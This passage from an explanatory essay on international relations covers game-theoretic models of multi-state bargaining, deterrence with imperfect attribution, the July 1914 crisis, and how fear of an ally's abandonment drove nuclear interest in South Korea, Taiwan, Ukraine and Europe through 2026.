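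Another strike on Iran's nuclear program might not stop it, because nobody outside Iran can say where the uranium is. The simple calculation left out this possibility. If the suspicion is 35 percent and a strike brings a loss of 20, striking beats never acting only if it has at least a 57 percent chance of stopping the program. Bombs can close tunnels and destroy centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, but they are much less likely to destroy a few hundred kilograms of uranium that Iran may already have moved.

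## What changes when more than two states are involved?

When Israel attacked Iran in 2025, it mattered whether the United States would join, because only American bombs could do serious damage at Fordow. Most of the models described so far leave out such third parties. If two states know each other's strength and can keep their promises, there is always a settlement that both prefer to war, but when a third state is involved, there may be no settlement that lasts.

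### Three states and no safe division

Suppose A, B and C dispute a territory worth 1. Any two can attack the third, and win with probability 0.9. War destroys 10 percent of the territory, and the losing side gets nothing. An attacking pair therefore has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which the partners share.

A peaceful division is safe only if it gives every pair at least 0.81. If the shares are a, b and c, then

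a + b ≥ 0.81, a + c ≥ 0.81 and b + c ≥ 0.81.

Adding the three conditions gives 2(a + b + c) ≥ 2.43, so the shares would have to add up to at least 1.215, but there is only 1 to divide.

Suppose A and B get 0.405 each and C gets 0.19. A and B have no reason to attack C, but B and C together hold only 0.595 and can expect 0.81 if they attack A. They can split that so that B gets 0.51 and C gets 0.3, which is better for both. A could give up part of its share to prevent this, but then some other pair would gain by attacking.

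Game theorists call the set of divisions that no coalition can improve on the core, and here the core is empty. If each pair of states expects v from attacking the third, the three shares must add up to at least 3v/2 to prevent an attack. Since the shares total 1, a safe division exists only if v is at most 2/3. If war destroys 10 percent of what is at stake, a pair's chance of winning can be no higher than about 74 percent for a safe division to exist.

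States can still avoid war when the core is empty. If A and B have firmly agreed to act together, C expects only 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 from fighting. C can keep between 0.09 and 0.19 and concede the rest, and both sides are better off than at war. The width of this bargaining range equals the value that war would destroy, just as it does between two states. But C can then offer A or B a better deal to change sides.

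*Multilateral War Bargaining* (Krainin 2014) presents a one-off model with three states and no private information. The states always avoid war, but the threat of war still determines who allies with whom. A stable outcome always exists under the paper's assumptions, so three-state bargaining need not be as unstable as the example above.

### Why partners may refuse to attack

The example also assumes that A and B will share the spoils as agreed. Suppose the three states start with a third of the territory each. B expects 0.405 from joining A against C if they split the spoils equally. But once C is gone, nobody is left to help B against A. If there is a chance t that A will turn on B and take everything, B expects only 0.405(1 − t). When t exceeds about 18 percent, this is less than the third B already has, so B should refuse to attack.

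Emerson Niou, Peter Ordeshook and Gregory Rose developed this idea in *The Balance of Power* (1989). In their theory, a state with more than half of all resources can eliminate the others. Suppose A, B and C each have a third, and A and B threaten C. C can give A a sixth of the total, which leaves A with a half, B with a third and C with a sixth. B and C together can then just hold off A. B will not help A destroy C, because if A gained any more it would have over half and could eliminate B next. C survives with half of its original resources.

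Real governments cannot measure power this precisely, and if C gives away slightly too much, A can destroy both of the others. Partners also sometimes trust each other enough to eliminate a victim together. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided the last of Poland among themselves in 1795 and did not go on to eliminate one another.

### When no compromise satisfies everyone

States often disagree about policies they cannot simply divide into shares, such as who should govern a country. *More dangerous than dyads* (Gallop, 2016) shows that three states in such a dispute may have no acceptable compromise, even if they know everything about each other and any agreement would be perfectly enforced.

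In his model, policies lie on a line, and each state loses more the further the result is from the policy it wants. Suppose A wants 0, B wants 0.1 and C wants 1. The three are equally strong, and the winner of a war imposes its own policy. Fighting lowers A's payoff by 0.05, B's by 0.2 and C's by 0.35.

If A fights B alone, it has an even chance of ending up 0.1 from its favorite policy. Its expected loss is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.10, so it will reject any policy above 0.10. If C fights A alone, its expected loss is 0.5 × 1 + 0.35 = 0.85, so it will reject any policy below 0.15. No policy satisfies both. Without B, A and C could agree on anything from 0.15 to 0.55. B makes agreement impossible because A would rather fight B over a small difference than accept what C demands.

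If A fights either B or C, the remaining state stays out. C expects to lose 0.95 if it lets A and B fight, and about 0.98 if it joins the war. B also does slightly better by staying out of a war between A and C.

Now suppose war costs C only 0.30. C would join a war between A and B, because its expected loss from joining falls to about 0.93. A would then have to fight both, with an expected loss of about 0.42, so it would accept any policy up to 0.42. C now insists on at least 0.20, which still leaves plenty of room for agreement. C's lower cost of war makes peace possible because its threat to intervene is now credible. Gallop thinks a similar threat protects Taiwan, which China might attack if it expected the United States to stay out.

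In the model, C cannot pay A to accept a policy that A dislikes, and such a payment could restore the missing compromise. Gallop also excludes disputes in which each state wants a larger share, as in the partition of Poland, and says the results would be quite different there. He finds that formal alliances do not remove the danger unless allies fight much better together than their separate strengths suggest.

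He also reports that about 15 percent of military disputes with more than two participants became wars, compared with 2 percent of those with only two. This doesn't show that extra participants cause wars, since serious disputes are more likely to draw other states in.

In a working paper, Joseph Ruggiero, a doctoral candidate at Princeton, uses disputes from 1816 to 2014 to estimate how states that might join a war affect an attacker's choice. He finds that economic networks make outsiders less willing to join. This keeps wars smaller but leads to more attacks, as in the example where C's high costs left A free to attack B. He also estimates that China is becoming less willing to fight over Taiwan, because it is more likely to face American opposition and less likely to get Russian help.

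### Does the number of states matter?

In *War and Stability in Dynamic International Systems*, Krainin and Wiseman (2016) model any number of countries whose strength changes over time, partly by chance and partly with how much each consumes. In their model, if the countries are patient enough, war is inevitable and quickly spreads to the other countries. It may spread because the winner of the first war becomes stronger, which gives the others a preventive motive to fight before it grows further.

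Less patient countries can keep the peace more easily if they are equally strong, or if something preserves the inequalities between them. Adding countries has no consistent effect on peace. This conflicts with Motin's (2024) argument in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* that systems with three great powers are more warlike than systems with two or with more than three. He also claims that the two weaker powers usually ally against the strongest, which would make the three-state coalition example relevant in practice. Few systems have had exactly three great powers, so his claim about war rests on few cases. It may matter again as China's nuclear arsenal grows alongside those of the United States and Russia.

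### Provocateurs and hidden attackers

A third party without an army can also start a war between two states. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström 2012) models two leaders who each choose a peaceful or aggressive action, and an extremist who sends a message that both can see. If each leader becomes more aggressive when he expects aggression from the other, a hawkish extremist can make conflict more likely. In the stag hunt with the 12 percent threshold, an outrage that raises each side's estimate of the chance that the other will attack from 5 to 15 percent would be enough to start a war that neither leader wants.

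The extremist's power depends on how the leaders respond to each other. If aggression by one side makes the other back down, a dovish extremist can manipulate them but a hawkish one cannot. The dovish extremist's message makes one leader more peaceful and the other more aggressive. For instance, a large peace protest in one country might encourage its rival to push harder.

The November 2008 terrorist attack in Mumbai came when Pakistan's president wanted better relations with India. In Kellogg Insight's *A Strategy for Peace*, the two economists suggest that militants sponsored by Pakistan's intelligence service wanted to inflame the conflict with India because the conflict relieved pressure on extremists. If so, the militants only partly succeeded, since relations worsened but India did not respond with force.

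Deterrence becomes harder when the victim does not know who attacked it, as often happens with cyberattacks. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models several possible attackers and one defender, who has only imperfect evidence of who was responsible. The defender wants to retaliate only against the guilty party.

Suppose X and Y attack a defender equally often, and the defender cannot tell from the evidence which one is responsible. It retaliates against anyone it thinks at least 40 percent likely to be guilty. Each is 50 percent likely to be responsible for a given attack, so both face retaliation. If X starts attacking twice as often, the chance that Y is responsible for a given attack falls to a third. Y can now attack without facing retaliation, so X's aggression encourages Y's. Baliga and colleagues find this effect even though the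 attackers do not coordinate.

Better detection can sometimes weaken deterrence. Baliga and colleagues show that deterrence improves if the defender has fewer false alarms, or if it misses attacks that it would otherwise have blamed on the wrong party. But deterrence can get worse if the defender detects more attacks that are hard to attribute, or if it insists on too much certainty. A defender also does better if it can commit in advance to a policy of retaliation, though that policy should not always be harsher than what it would do without the commitment.

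### Players nobody has seen

In all of these models, the players know who else is in the game. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) drops this assumption. It starts from the "Dark Forest" argument, named after a novel by Liu Cixin, that a civilization should immediately destroy any other it discovers. Dam's model applies to agents in general, which can strike a newly found neighbor, cooperate with it or do neither.

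The agent making the choice wants to survive as long as possible, but it can never be sure it has found every other agent nearby. Agents it has not seen may attack it, help it or strike the neighbor, and their response may depend on what it does. No attack is certain to succeed, and the neighbor and the unseen agents may be close enough to respond in the next period.

Suppose striking is the better choice if no unseen agent does anything, and that it gives the agent m more expected periods of survival. Let a be its chance of getting through a period in which nobody attacks it, and n the number of later periods that matter, at least two. Striking then remains better under every possible belief about the unseen agents only if the chance that one of them acts is no more than

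m/(m + a(n − 1)).

In one of Dam's examples, the neighbor is certain to keep attacking, the agent has a 90 percent chance of surviving a quiet period, and there are two later periods. The agent can expect 2.63 periods if it strikes and 1.91 if it holds back, so m, the gain from striking, is 0.722. In the worst case for striking, an unseen agent destroys the neighbor anyway, then helps the agent if it held back and attacks it if it struck. Striking then leaves the agent up to 0.9 periods worse off than holding back. The threshold is 0.722/(0.722 + 0.9), or about 45 percent. With two hundred later periods, it falls to about 4 percent.

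The threshold is always below one half because m is always smaller than a(n − 1). So if there is an even chance that an unseen agent acts, any argument for striking first that assumes nothing about the unseen agents fails, unless the agent deciding knows that every other course would destroy it. The same limit applies to arguments for cooperating or doing nothing. At an even chance, some belief about the unseen agents always favors another course, but Dam does not conclude that striking is wrong, because the agent may have good reasons to reject that belief.

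Changing the assumptions can raise the threshold. If unseen agents never help, it rises from 4 percent to about 47 percent in the two-hundred-period example. Without help, the threshold for cooperating with a neighbor whose behavior is fully known can come close to 100 percent, but the threshold for striking stays below 50 percent. Slow replies also raise the threshold. Over six later periods, the threshold for striking the aggressor is about 40 percent if unseen agents can reply at once and 77 percent if the nearest one takes five periods.

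States usually know which other states exist, so the result does not apply directly to a diplomatic crisis. But a government may know very little about what a particular outsider will do, and that was a serious problem in 1914.

### Five powers in July 1914

In 1914, Serbia's quarrel with Austria-Hungary drew in the great powers because each feared what would happen if it stayed out. On 28 June, a Bosnian Serb assassinated Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Germany promised Austria-Hungary its support in early July. Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July and declared war five days later.

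| Power | What its leaders feared | What they hoped for |
|---|---|---|
| Austria-Hungary | South Slav nationalism would break up the empire | Germany would keep Russia out |
| Germany | Russia would become too strong, and Austria would collapse | Russia would back down, or Britain would stay neutral |
| Russia | It would lose its influence in the Balkans | Austria would stop once Russia mobilized |
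| France | It would have to face Germany alone | Russia would attack Germany quickly |
| Britain | Germany would dominate the continent | Germany would restrain Austria |

Austria's position resembles the choice between resisting and submitting described earlier. Suppose its leaders valued a successful local war at 10, a general war at −50 and a peaceful settlement at −5. Their critical risk, the highest chance of general war they would accept, is 15/60, or 25 percent. If they thought peace would lead to the empire's collapse, and valued it at −30, their critical risk would rise to 40/60, or 67 percent. German support could also persuade them to attack without changing these values. If they thought German support cut the risk of a general war from 40 percent to 20, the risk would be acceptable even at the lower limit of 25 percent.

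Germany had a preventive motive. Russia was expanding its army and building railways that would bring troops to the German border faster, and much of this was due to be finished around 1917. In the letter where he predicted "blustering" in St. Petersburg, Jagow also warned that Russia would be ready to fight within a few years and would then crush Germany by weight of numbers. He expected Germany and its allies to grow weaker in the meantime. Like Japan's leaders in 1941, German leaders thought their position would worsen if they waited, but the letter also shows that Jagow hoped Russia would stay out.

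The powers' military plans linked their decisions. Russia ordered a partial mobilization against Austria on 29 July, but its generals warned that this would disrupt any later mobilization against Germany. The Tsar approved full mobilization the next day. Germany planned to defeat France quickly, before Russia could bring its whole army to the front, so each day of Russian mobilization made that plan less likely to work. German mobilization was almost an act of war, since it required troops to enter Belgium within days. Russia's attempt to warn Austria by mobilizing therefore put pressure on Germany to attack France.

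Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France on 3 August. It invaded Belgium the next day, and Britain entered the war. Historians still disagree about how to divide the blame. Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that German leaders wanted a major war, while Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spreads responsibility more widely and examines Russian and French decisions more closely.

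### Misjudging Russia and Britain

Germany's reaction when Britain became less ambiguous supports Fearon's explanation that states conceal their resolve. On 29 July the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, warned the German ambassador that Britain might not stay out if France was drawn in. Within hours, Bethmann Hollweg was urging Austria to negotiate.

Suppose German leaders valued a continental war without Britain at 5, one against Britain at −20 and backing down at −5. They should risk war only if the chance of British intervention is below 40 percent, so an earlier warning might have stopped them. But Grey feared that a firm promise of support would make France and Russia less willing to compromise, a risk that doesn't arise when only two states are involved. He also doubted that his own cabinet would agree to such a promise.

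If Fischer was right, better information about Britain might have made less difference. Fearon acknowledges that historians dispute whether the First World War was unwanted. But even on Fischer's reading, there must be a reason why no bargain could satisfy Germany, and the expected growth of Russian power could be that reason.

The political scientists Frank Zagare and Marc Kilgour concentrate on what each side learned as the crisis developed. In the escalation game they set out in *Perfect Deterrence* (2000), neither side knows how far the other is willing to go. The challenger makes a demand, and the defender can concede, respond in kind or escalate. If the defender responds in kind, the challenger decides whether to escalate. If it does, the defender must either back down or enter all-out conflict.

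Zagare treats Austria as the challenger and Russia as the defender. Russia had conceded in 1909, after Austria annexed Bosnia, because it was still weak from its defeat by Japan and had little French support. By 1914 it had rearmed and had France's support, and its partial mobilization surprised both Vienna and Berlin. German leaders decided that Russia was prepared for a major war, but Austrian leaders thought it would still back down if they pressed on.

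Suppose Vienna had thought there was a 70 percent chance that Russia would concede at once, a 20 percent chance that it would mobilize partially and then back down, and a 10 percent chance that it would fight. Russia's partial mobilization ruled out the first possibility, so Vienna's estimate of the chance that Russia would fight would have risen to 10/30, or 33 percent. If Berlin had started with the 20 and 10 percent figures reversed, its estimate would have risen to 67 percent. If both had been willing to escalate at any risk below 50 percent, Vienna would have gone on and Berlin would have stopped.

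The game can also explain why the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 ended differently. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took the American blockade as a sign that the United States was prepared to go further and agreed to withdraw his missiles. The same model can therefore account for a concession, a war and a compromise. But it has several equilibria, and Zagare chooses among them using what historians say the leaders believed, so the match with 1914 is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

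The Austrian evidence is also ambiguous, because two different explanations would each have led Austria to invade. Jack Levy (1990) argued in *Preferences, Constraints, and Choices in July 1914* that Austria preferred a continental war to a negotiated peace, since it avoided mediation throughout the crisis. William Jannen, in *The Lions of July* (1996), thinks its leaders did not take the threat of Russian intervention seriously.

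A game between Austria and Russia also leaves out the confusion within Germany. On 30 July, Bethmann Hollweg was asking Austria to negotiate while Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, was urging it to mobilize against Russia. Austria's leaders could choose which advice to follow.

### Chain-ganging and buck-passing

*Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, by Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder (1990), describes two opposite mistakes that states make when there are several great powers. In chain-ganging, a state follows a reckless ally into war because it thinks it could not survive the ally's defeat. In buck-passing, each state leaves it to the others to stop an aggressor, and perhaps nobody does. Christensen and Snyder argue that leaders chain themselves to allies when they believe attackers have the advantage, because an ally could fall before help arrived. When leaders believe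 defense is stronger, they pass the buck because they think they can safely wait.

States can be more tempted to pass the buck when there are more of them. Suppose stopping an aggressor is worth 10 to each of several states, and any one of them can do it alone but loses 4 by acting, for a net gain of 6. In the equilibrium where all of them choose at random, each must expect a 60 percent chance that another state will act, which makes waiting worth 6 too. With two states, each acts with probability 0.6, so there is a 16 percent chance that neither does. With three, the chance that nobody acts rises to about 25 percent.

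Christensen and Snyder use chain-ganging to explain 1914 and buck-passing to explain the 1930s, when Britain, France and the Soviet Union failed to combine against Hitler. Chain-ganging fits Germany, which depended on Austria as its only reliable great-power ally, and France, which could not easily let Germany defeat Russia because it would then have faced Germany alone. Most European armies believed in attacking quickly, although trench warfare soon showed how strong the defense was.

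Germany promised its support before Austria settled on an ultimatum, then pressed Austria to act quickly, so it was not simply entrapped by its ally, as the image of a chain suggests. Alliances also did not bind every power equally. Italy was allied with Germany and Austria, but it declared itself neutral in August 1914 and joined the other side the following year.

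## What do states do when they fear their protector will abandon them?

Abandonment is an ally's failure to give the support it promised or led others to expect, as when Italy declared itself neutral in August 1914 and Germany and Austria-Hungary lost support they had hoped for. The opposite danger is entrapment, in which an ally's conflict draws a state into a fight against its own interest. Snyder (1984) argues in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* that protecting against one of these dangers makes the other worse. Firm support from a protector calms its ally's fear of abandonment, but the ally may then take a harder line with its enemies, which raises the protector's risk of entrapment. The protector can reduce that risk by holding back, but its ally may then stop relying on it.

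The protector also has to deter the adversary. Snyder points out that a firm, explicit commitment does this better, but a vague one gives the protector more power over its ally. The British foreign secretary faced this trade-off in July 1914.

The ally that needs the other more has to make the concessions. Before 1914, France gave Russia firmer promises of support but demanded firmer ones from Britain, because it had more bargaining power over Britain than over Russia. In the Cold War, Western Europe depended heavily on the United States, but the United States had its own strong interest in containing the Soviet Union. Snyder therefore thought the dilemma was weaker in NATO than among the powers of 1914.

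### How a guarantee can embolden an ally

Suppose a small state values winning a dispute at 10, backing down at −5 and fighting a war alone at −50. Its critical risk, the highest chance of war it will accept before it backs down, is 15/60, or 25 percent. If a protector is certain to help and its help reduces the loss from war to 10, the critical risk rises to 15/20, or 75 percent. The small state can then be much more stubborn, and the protector bears part of the losses from any war that results.

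A protector can limit this effect by promising help only if its ally did not provoke the attack. The ally would still expect to lose 50 in a war it provoked, so its critical risk in such a dispute would stay at 25 percent. This works only if both the adversary and the ally believe that the protector would stay out of such a war.

According to RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?*, scholars have found no war in which the United States fought for an ally that U.S. commitments had emboldened. The United States has allied with states it considered risky, but it attached conditions. Those conditions may partly explain why scholars have found no such wars, so the record does not show that protectors can safely promise unconditional help.

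A protector that keeps its commitment vague can still be drawn into a crisis. The Strategist's *How allies pull the US toward nuclear conflict* gives the example of 1958, when China shelled Quemoy and Matsu, two island groups held by Taiwan. The United States had deliberately kept its commitment vague but still sent warships to escort Taiwan's supply convoys. Leaders may step in because they fear that staying out would damage their credibility elsewhere.

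### What doubt can lead a state to do

A state that doubts its protector may give in to its adversary. Czechoslovakia ceded its border regions to Germany in 1938 after its ally France, along with Britain, made clear that neither country would fight for them. Such a state may also look for another protector, as Pakistan did when it moved closer to China after the United States cut off arms supplies during the 1965 war with India.

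Some states that fear abandonment provoke a crisis. In June 1953, South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, feared that an armistice with North Korea would leave his country exposed. He released about 25,000 prisoners of war, which threatened to wreck the talks. The United States secured his cooperation partly by agreeing to a defense treaty. A weaker ally can therefore gain protection by showing how much trouble it could cause if left unprotected.

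The state may also build nuclear weapons. Suppose it sees a 0.2 chance of an attack that would cost it 100 if nobody helped. Its protector will come to the rescue with probability b, and a rescue would prevent the whole loss. If the state relies on its protector, its expected loss is

0.2 × 100 × (1 − b) = 20(1 − b).

Building a nuclear deterrent would remove the danger of this attack but lower the state's payoff by 3. It would also carry a 10 percent risk that the adversary launches a preventive attack on the program, which would lower the payoff by another 50. The expected loss from building is therefore 3 + 0.1 × 50 = 8. The state builds when its expected loss from relying on its protector, 20(1 − b), exceeds 8, which happens when b is below 0.6. It therefore relies on its protector if it thinks the protector is 70 percent likely to come, but builds if it thinks the chance is 50 percent.

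If an attack would end the state, for a loss of 1,000, the state should build unless it is at least 96 percent sure of rescue. Few protectors can inspire that much confidence. But if the state would also lose 1,000 in the preventive attack, the expected loss from building rises to 103, and the state should build only if it is less than about 49 percent sure of rescue.

The chance of attack also depends on b, because the adversary makes its own estimate of whether the protector will fight. Suppose the adversary would gain 10 from an unopposed attack and lose 30 if the protector fought. It can expect to gain by attacking only when b is below 0.25. If doubts about the protector raise the chance of attack from 0.2 to 0.4, the state should build whenever b is below 0.8.

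The protector compares what it would lose by fighting with what it would lose by abandoning its ally. If fighting would mean a loss of 40 and abandonment a loss of 30 in influence, it will stay out. Stationing troops in the ally's territory can change this decision. If an attack would kill many of those troops, the loss from staying out might rise to 60, and the protector would fight.

The example leaves out the dangerous period before the deterrent is ready. If half the danger of the original attack falls in that period, building the deterrent removes only the other half, and the state should build only when 10(1 − b) exceeds 8, which means b is below 0.2. The example also leaves out accidents, sanctions and the chance that neighbors will build nuclear weapons in response. Even a finished deterrent may not stop small attacks.

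### South Korea's program

South Korea had an American defense treaty, American troops and American nuclear weapons on its soil, but still tried to build its own bomb. In *Atomic Assurance*, Lanoszka (2018) argues that allies judge a nuclear guarantee largely by the conventional forces the protector has stationed locally.

In 1968 North Korean commandos tried to kill South Korean President Park Chung-hee, and North Korea seized the American ship USS *Pueblo*. The following year it shot down an American reconnaissance plane. Park wanted the United States to promise automatic retaliation for the next serious raid, but an American envoy refused. Even so, Park did not begin exploring nuclear weapons until 1970, when President Richard Nixon decided to withdraw one of the two American divisions in South Korea.

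That decision reduced American forces in South Korea from about 61,000 troops to about 40,000. South Korean leaders had expected the United States to keep its troops there while South Korea was helping it fight in Vietnam. Vice President Spiro Agnew added to their fears by saying that all American troops would leave within five years. Washington was also seeking better relations with China, North Korea's ally.

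South Korea set up two agencies to examine its options and began a weapons program, Project 890, in 1972. It signed a contract for the design of a French plant that could extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, and sought a Canadian reactor well suited to producing plutonium. In 1974 the program was still mostly plans.

The timing supports Lanoszka's explanation. North Korea had been a threat for years, and the number of American nuclear weapons in South Korea had not fallen, but the number of American troops had. He acknowledges that no direct evidence links the troop cut to the nuclear program.

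American officials discovered the program in late 1974, a few months after India had tested a nuclear device. They threatened to block financing for a South Korean power reactor and pressed France, Canada and Belgium to withhold sensitive technology. South Korea was vulnerable to this pressure because its fast-growing industry needed nuclear power. President Gerald Ford's administration also shelved plans for further troop changes. In 1975, South Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars most countries from building nuclear weapons. The deal for the French plant also collapsed.

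It is unclear whether Washington threatened to end the alliance. In interviews decades later, people recalled Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld threatening to review the whole relationship. But a British ambassador wrote that his American colleague had told him of narrower threats to stop economic aid and remove the nuclear weapons.

The plan of Ford's successor, Jimmy Carter, to withdraw all American ground troops soon threatened Ford's success. South Korean officials began to hint publicly that their country might seek nuclear weapons. Two suggested to the American ambassador that Washington place South Korea under its "nuclear umbrella", as it had Japan. He was surprised, because the umbrella already covered South Korea. Carter eventually dropped his plan, but South Korea continued to break nuclear safeguards rules into the early 1980s.

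### Taiwan's program

Taiwan started earlier, after China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964. It bought a Canadian research reactor similar to the one that later supplied the plutonium for India's test, and the reactor was running by 1973. By then Taiwan also had reason to doubt American protection. Nixon had visited Beijing in 1972 and accepted the eventual withdrawal of American forces from Taiwan as a goal. The United States removed its nuclear weapons from the island in 1974. At the start of 1979, it recognized the government in Beijing instead of the one in Taiwan, and a year later it ended its defense treaty with Taiwan.

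Taiwan relied on the United States for the fuel and technology in its nuclear power plants. In 1976 and 1977 Washington used this dependence to make Taiwan promise not to extract plutonium and to close facilities that could help it do so. But Taiwan resumed sensitive work in the 1980s. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA, fled to the United States. American officials then forced Taiwan to shut down a research reactor.

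The United States could reassure South Korea by keeping troops there, but it could not reassure Taiwan the same way while preparing to withdraw. A 1979 American law provided for selling Taiwan defensive weapons but did not oblige the United States to fight for it. Taiwan had more reason to want a nuclear bomb after losing its defense treaty with the United States, but trying to build one had also become more dangerous.

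### Why a threat to leave can restrain an ally

A protector affects both a state's desire for nuclear weapons and its chance of getting them. Debs and Monteiro (2016) argue in *Nuclear Politics* that a reliable protector removes the need for a bomb, but an unreliable one may still protect its ally from preventive attack while the ally builds one. A weak ally that loses this protection may never finish its weapons. Debs and Monteiro find that no weak state has acquired nuclear weapons without a powerful ally.

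Suppose b is 0.4 in the earlier example, so that relying on the protector has an expected loss of 12, and building a loss of 8. The protector now threatens to leave if its ally builds. For a weak ally, losing the protector might raise the risk of a preventive attack from 10 to 30 percent. Building would then have an expected loss of 3 + 0.3 × 50 = 18, so the ally gives up the program. For a strong ally, the risk might rise only to 12 percent, and the expected loss from building to 9. It builds anyway, unless the protector raises b above 0.55 by making its guarantee more convincing.

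Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* uses West Germany's interest in nuclear weapons between 1954 and 1969 to argue that guarantees alone may not be enough, and that a protector may also have to threaten to leave. Miller (2016) explains in *Article Review 50* that Gerzhoy thinks this threat must come with a promise to stay if the ally complies. In the example, a weak ally gives up its program only if b is above 0.1. If the threat convinces the ally that the protector will probably leave whatever the ally does, and b falls to 0.05, the expected loss from relying on the protector is 19, so the ally builds nuclear weapons.

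Lanoszka takes this danger seriously and thinks economic and technological pressure works better than threats to leave. South Korea fits his view fairly well, because the best-documented American threats were about money and nuclear supplies. But the Ford administration also promised continued protection, as Gerzhoy recommends.

Miller points out that West Germany is a difficult case for Debs and Monteiro. It had hundreds of thousands of American troops on its soil and a protector that shared its fear of the Soviet Union, yet it was interested in nuclear weapons. Gerzhoy argues that this is because no ally can be sure a guarantee will last. By his count, 12 of the 27 states under American protection explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War.

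Miller suggests that before the 1970s, the United States had no reputation for trying to stop its allies' nuclear programs, which may explain why allies started them. Taiwan's return to nuclear work in the 1980s shows that the reputation the United States later gained did not always deter allies.

### Ukraine's assurances

Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and it agreed to give them up. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. Russia broke those promises by seizing Crimea in 2014 and again by launching a full invasion in 2022.

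The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep a nuclear deterrent because Russia might attack it and the West would not defend it. In 2023 former US president Bill Clinton said he felt terrible about having persuaded Ukraine to give up its nuclear weapons. He doubted that Russia would have invaded if Ukraine had kept them.

Critics of this view reply that Ukraine never had a working deterrent to give up. The warheads were on its territory, but Moscow controlled the launch codes. Ukraine had skilled engineers and a large missile industry, so it might have gained control eventually, but this would have taken time and money during an economic collapse, with Russia hostile and the United States threatening to isolate it. Russia's later invasions show that the promises failed, but not that Ukraine would have got through that period safely if it had tried to keep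 the weapons.

People also disagree about whether the United States and Britain abandoned Ukraine. American negotiators deliberately offered "assurances" rather than a guarantee like NATO's. The memorandum required its signatories to consult if questions arose about the commitments, and to appeal to the UN Security Council if there was a nuclear threat or attack. It did not oblige anyone to defend Ukraine. On this reading, only Russia broke the agreement, but many Ukrainians had expected more.

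After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western countries sent Ukraine large quantities of weapons but no combat forces. This help falls between rescue and abandonment, but the simple calculation allows for only those two outcomes. In October 2024, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine needed either nuclear weapons or membership in an alliance such as NATO. He soon added that Ukraine was not planning to build nuclear weapons.

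### Europe's doubts in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 the American defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told European allies that the United States could no longer focus mainly on their security. In March, Washington briefly stopped sending Ukraine weapons and intelligence, and Germany changed its constitution to allow more borrowing for defense. In June NATO members agreed to raise defense and related spending to 5 percent of national income by 2035.

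President Donald Trump had demanded that target, so it may reflect an effort to keep American protection as much as preparation for losing it. The National Interest's *The U.S. Burden-Sharing Dilemma* argues that a protector can get its allies to spend more by both assuring them of support and threatening to abandon them. But American threats can also make allies look for protection elsewhere. In January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on European countries that opposed his attempt to acquire Greenland from Denmark, a NATO member, though he soon withdrew the threat.

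Britain and France agreed in July 2025 that they could coordinate their nuclear forces. In March 2026 French president Emmanuel Macron said that France would increase its number of warheads and might temporarily station nuclear-armed aircraft in allied countries. France alone would still decide whether to use its nuclear weapons. No European government without nuclear weapons has announced a program to build its own. In a March 2025 Forsa poll, only about three in ten Germans favored a German program.

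### South Korea's doubts in 2026

*The Goldilocks Fallacy* (Sohn and Lee, 2026) recounts that Trump described North Korea as "unthreatening and respectful" in a social media post on 16 August 2026. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul wants the wheel, but Washington questions its readiness* reports that he had ordered a substantial cut in American military exercises with South Korea, citing his good relationship with the North Korean leader, Kim Jong-un. The South Korean government was already seeking to take over wartime command of its own forces from the United States. A presidential aide said South Korea wanted to change seats with the Americans, not make them get out of the car.

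The dispute over command also involves a risk of entrapment for South Korea. A senior American defense official said that before the transfer, the allies must be ready to defeat "all regional threats". The newspaper takes this to mean that Washington wants South Korea's help against China as well as North Korea.

South Korea is planning nuclear-powered submarines, though it has not decided to build nuclear weapons. After the American midterm elections in November 2026, its arms procurement agency approved a basic strategy for acquiring the submarines, with design work due to begin in 2027. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *South Korea's nuclear submarine plan faces new hurdles*, three vessels are expected in the late 2030s or later. Four Democratic senators had warned Trump in January that helping South Korea with the technology could weaken American efforts to stop the spread of nuclear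 weapons. South Korea needs American approval for the fuel, so Washington still has some of the leverage it used in the 1970s.

The main opposition party wants to go further. Its parliamentary leader said in September that it would look for ways to strengthen nuclear deterrence against North Korea (The Korea Times' *PPP floor leader to seek ways to bolster nuclear deterrence* (2026)). The Pentagon wants tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on or near the battlefield, to play a larger role in defending allies. But Bahk (2026), in *US unlikely to send tactical nuclear weapons back to Korean Peninsula*, thinks the US is unlikely to return them to South Korea, from which it withdrew them in 1991.

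Public opinion is more favorable to nuclear weapons than government policy is. A 2025 poll by the Asan Institute, a research group in Seoul, found that about three-quarters of South Koreans wanted their country to have its own nuclear weapons. In *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons*, Dang (2026) reports an American survey which found that support in either country could rise quickly if the other acquired them first. Respondents face no consequences for their answers, though, and support might fall if a nuclear program brought sanctions or a serious risk of war.

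South Korean commentators worry about an agreement between Trump and Kim that would protect only the United States. Park, in *North's nuclear threat tests South's diplomacy*, fears a "small deal" that would limit the missiles able to reach the American mainland but leave those aimed at South Korea. Choi, in *Why a North Korea-U.S. summit is cause for concern*, thinks North Korea could then use its remaining weapons to coerce the South. A U.S. president who no longer feared a North Korean strike on American cities might find it easier to defend Seoul, but he would also have less reason to care about the weapons that still threatened it.

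## How do nuclear weapons change the pressure to strike first?

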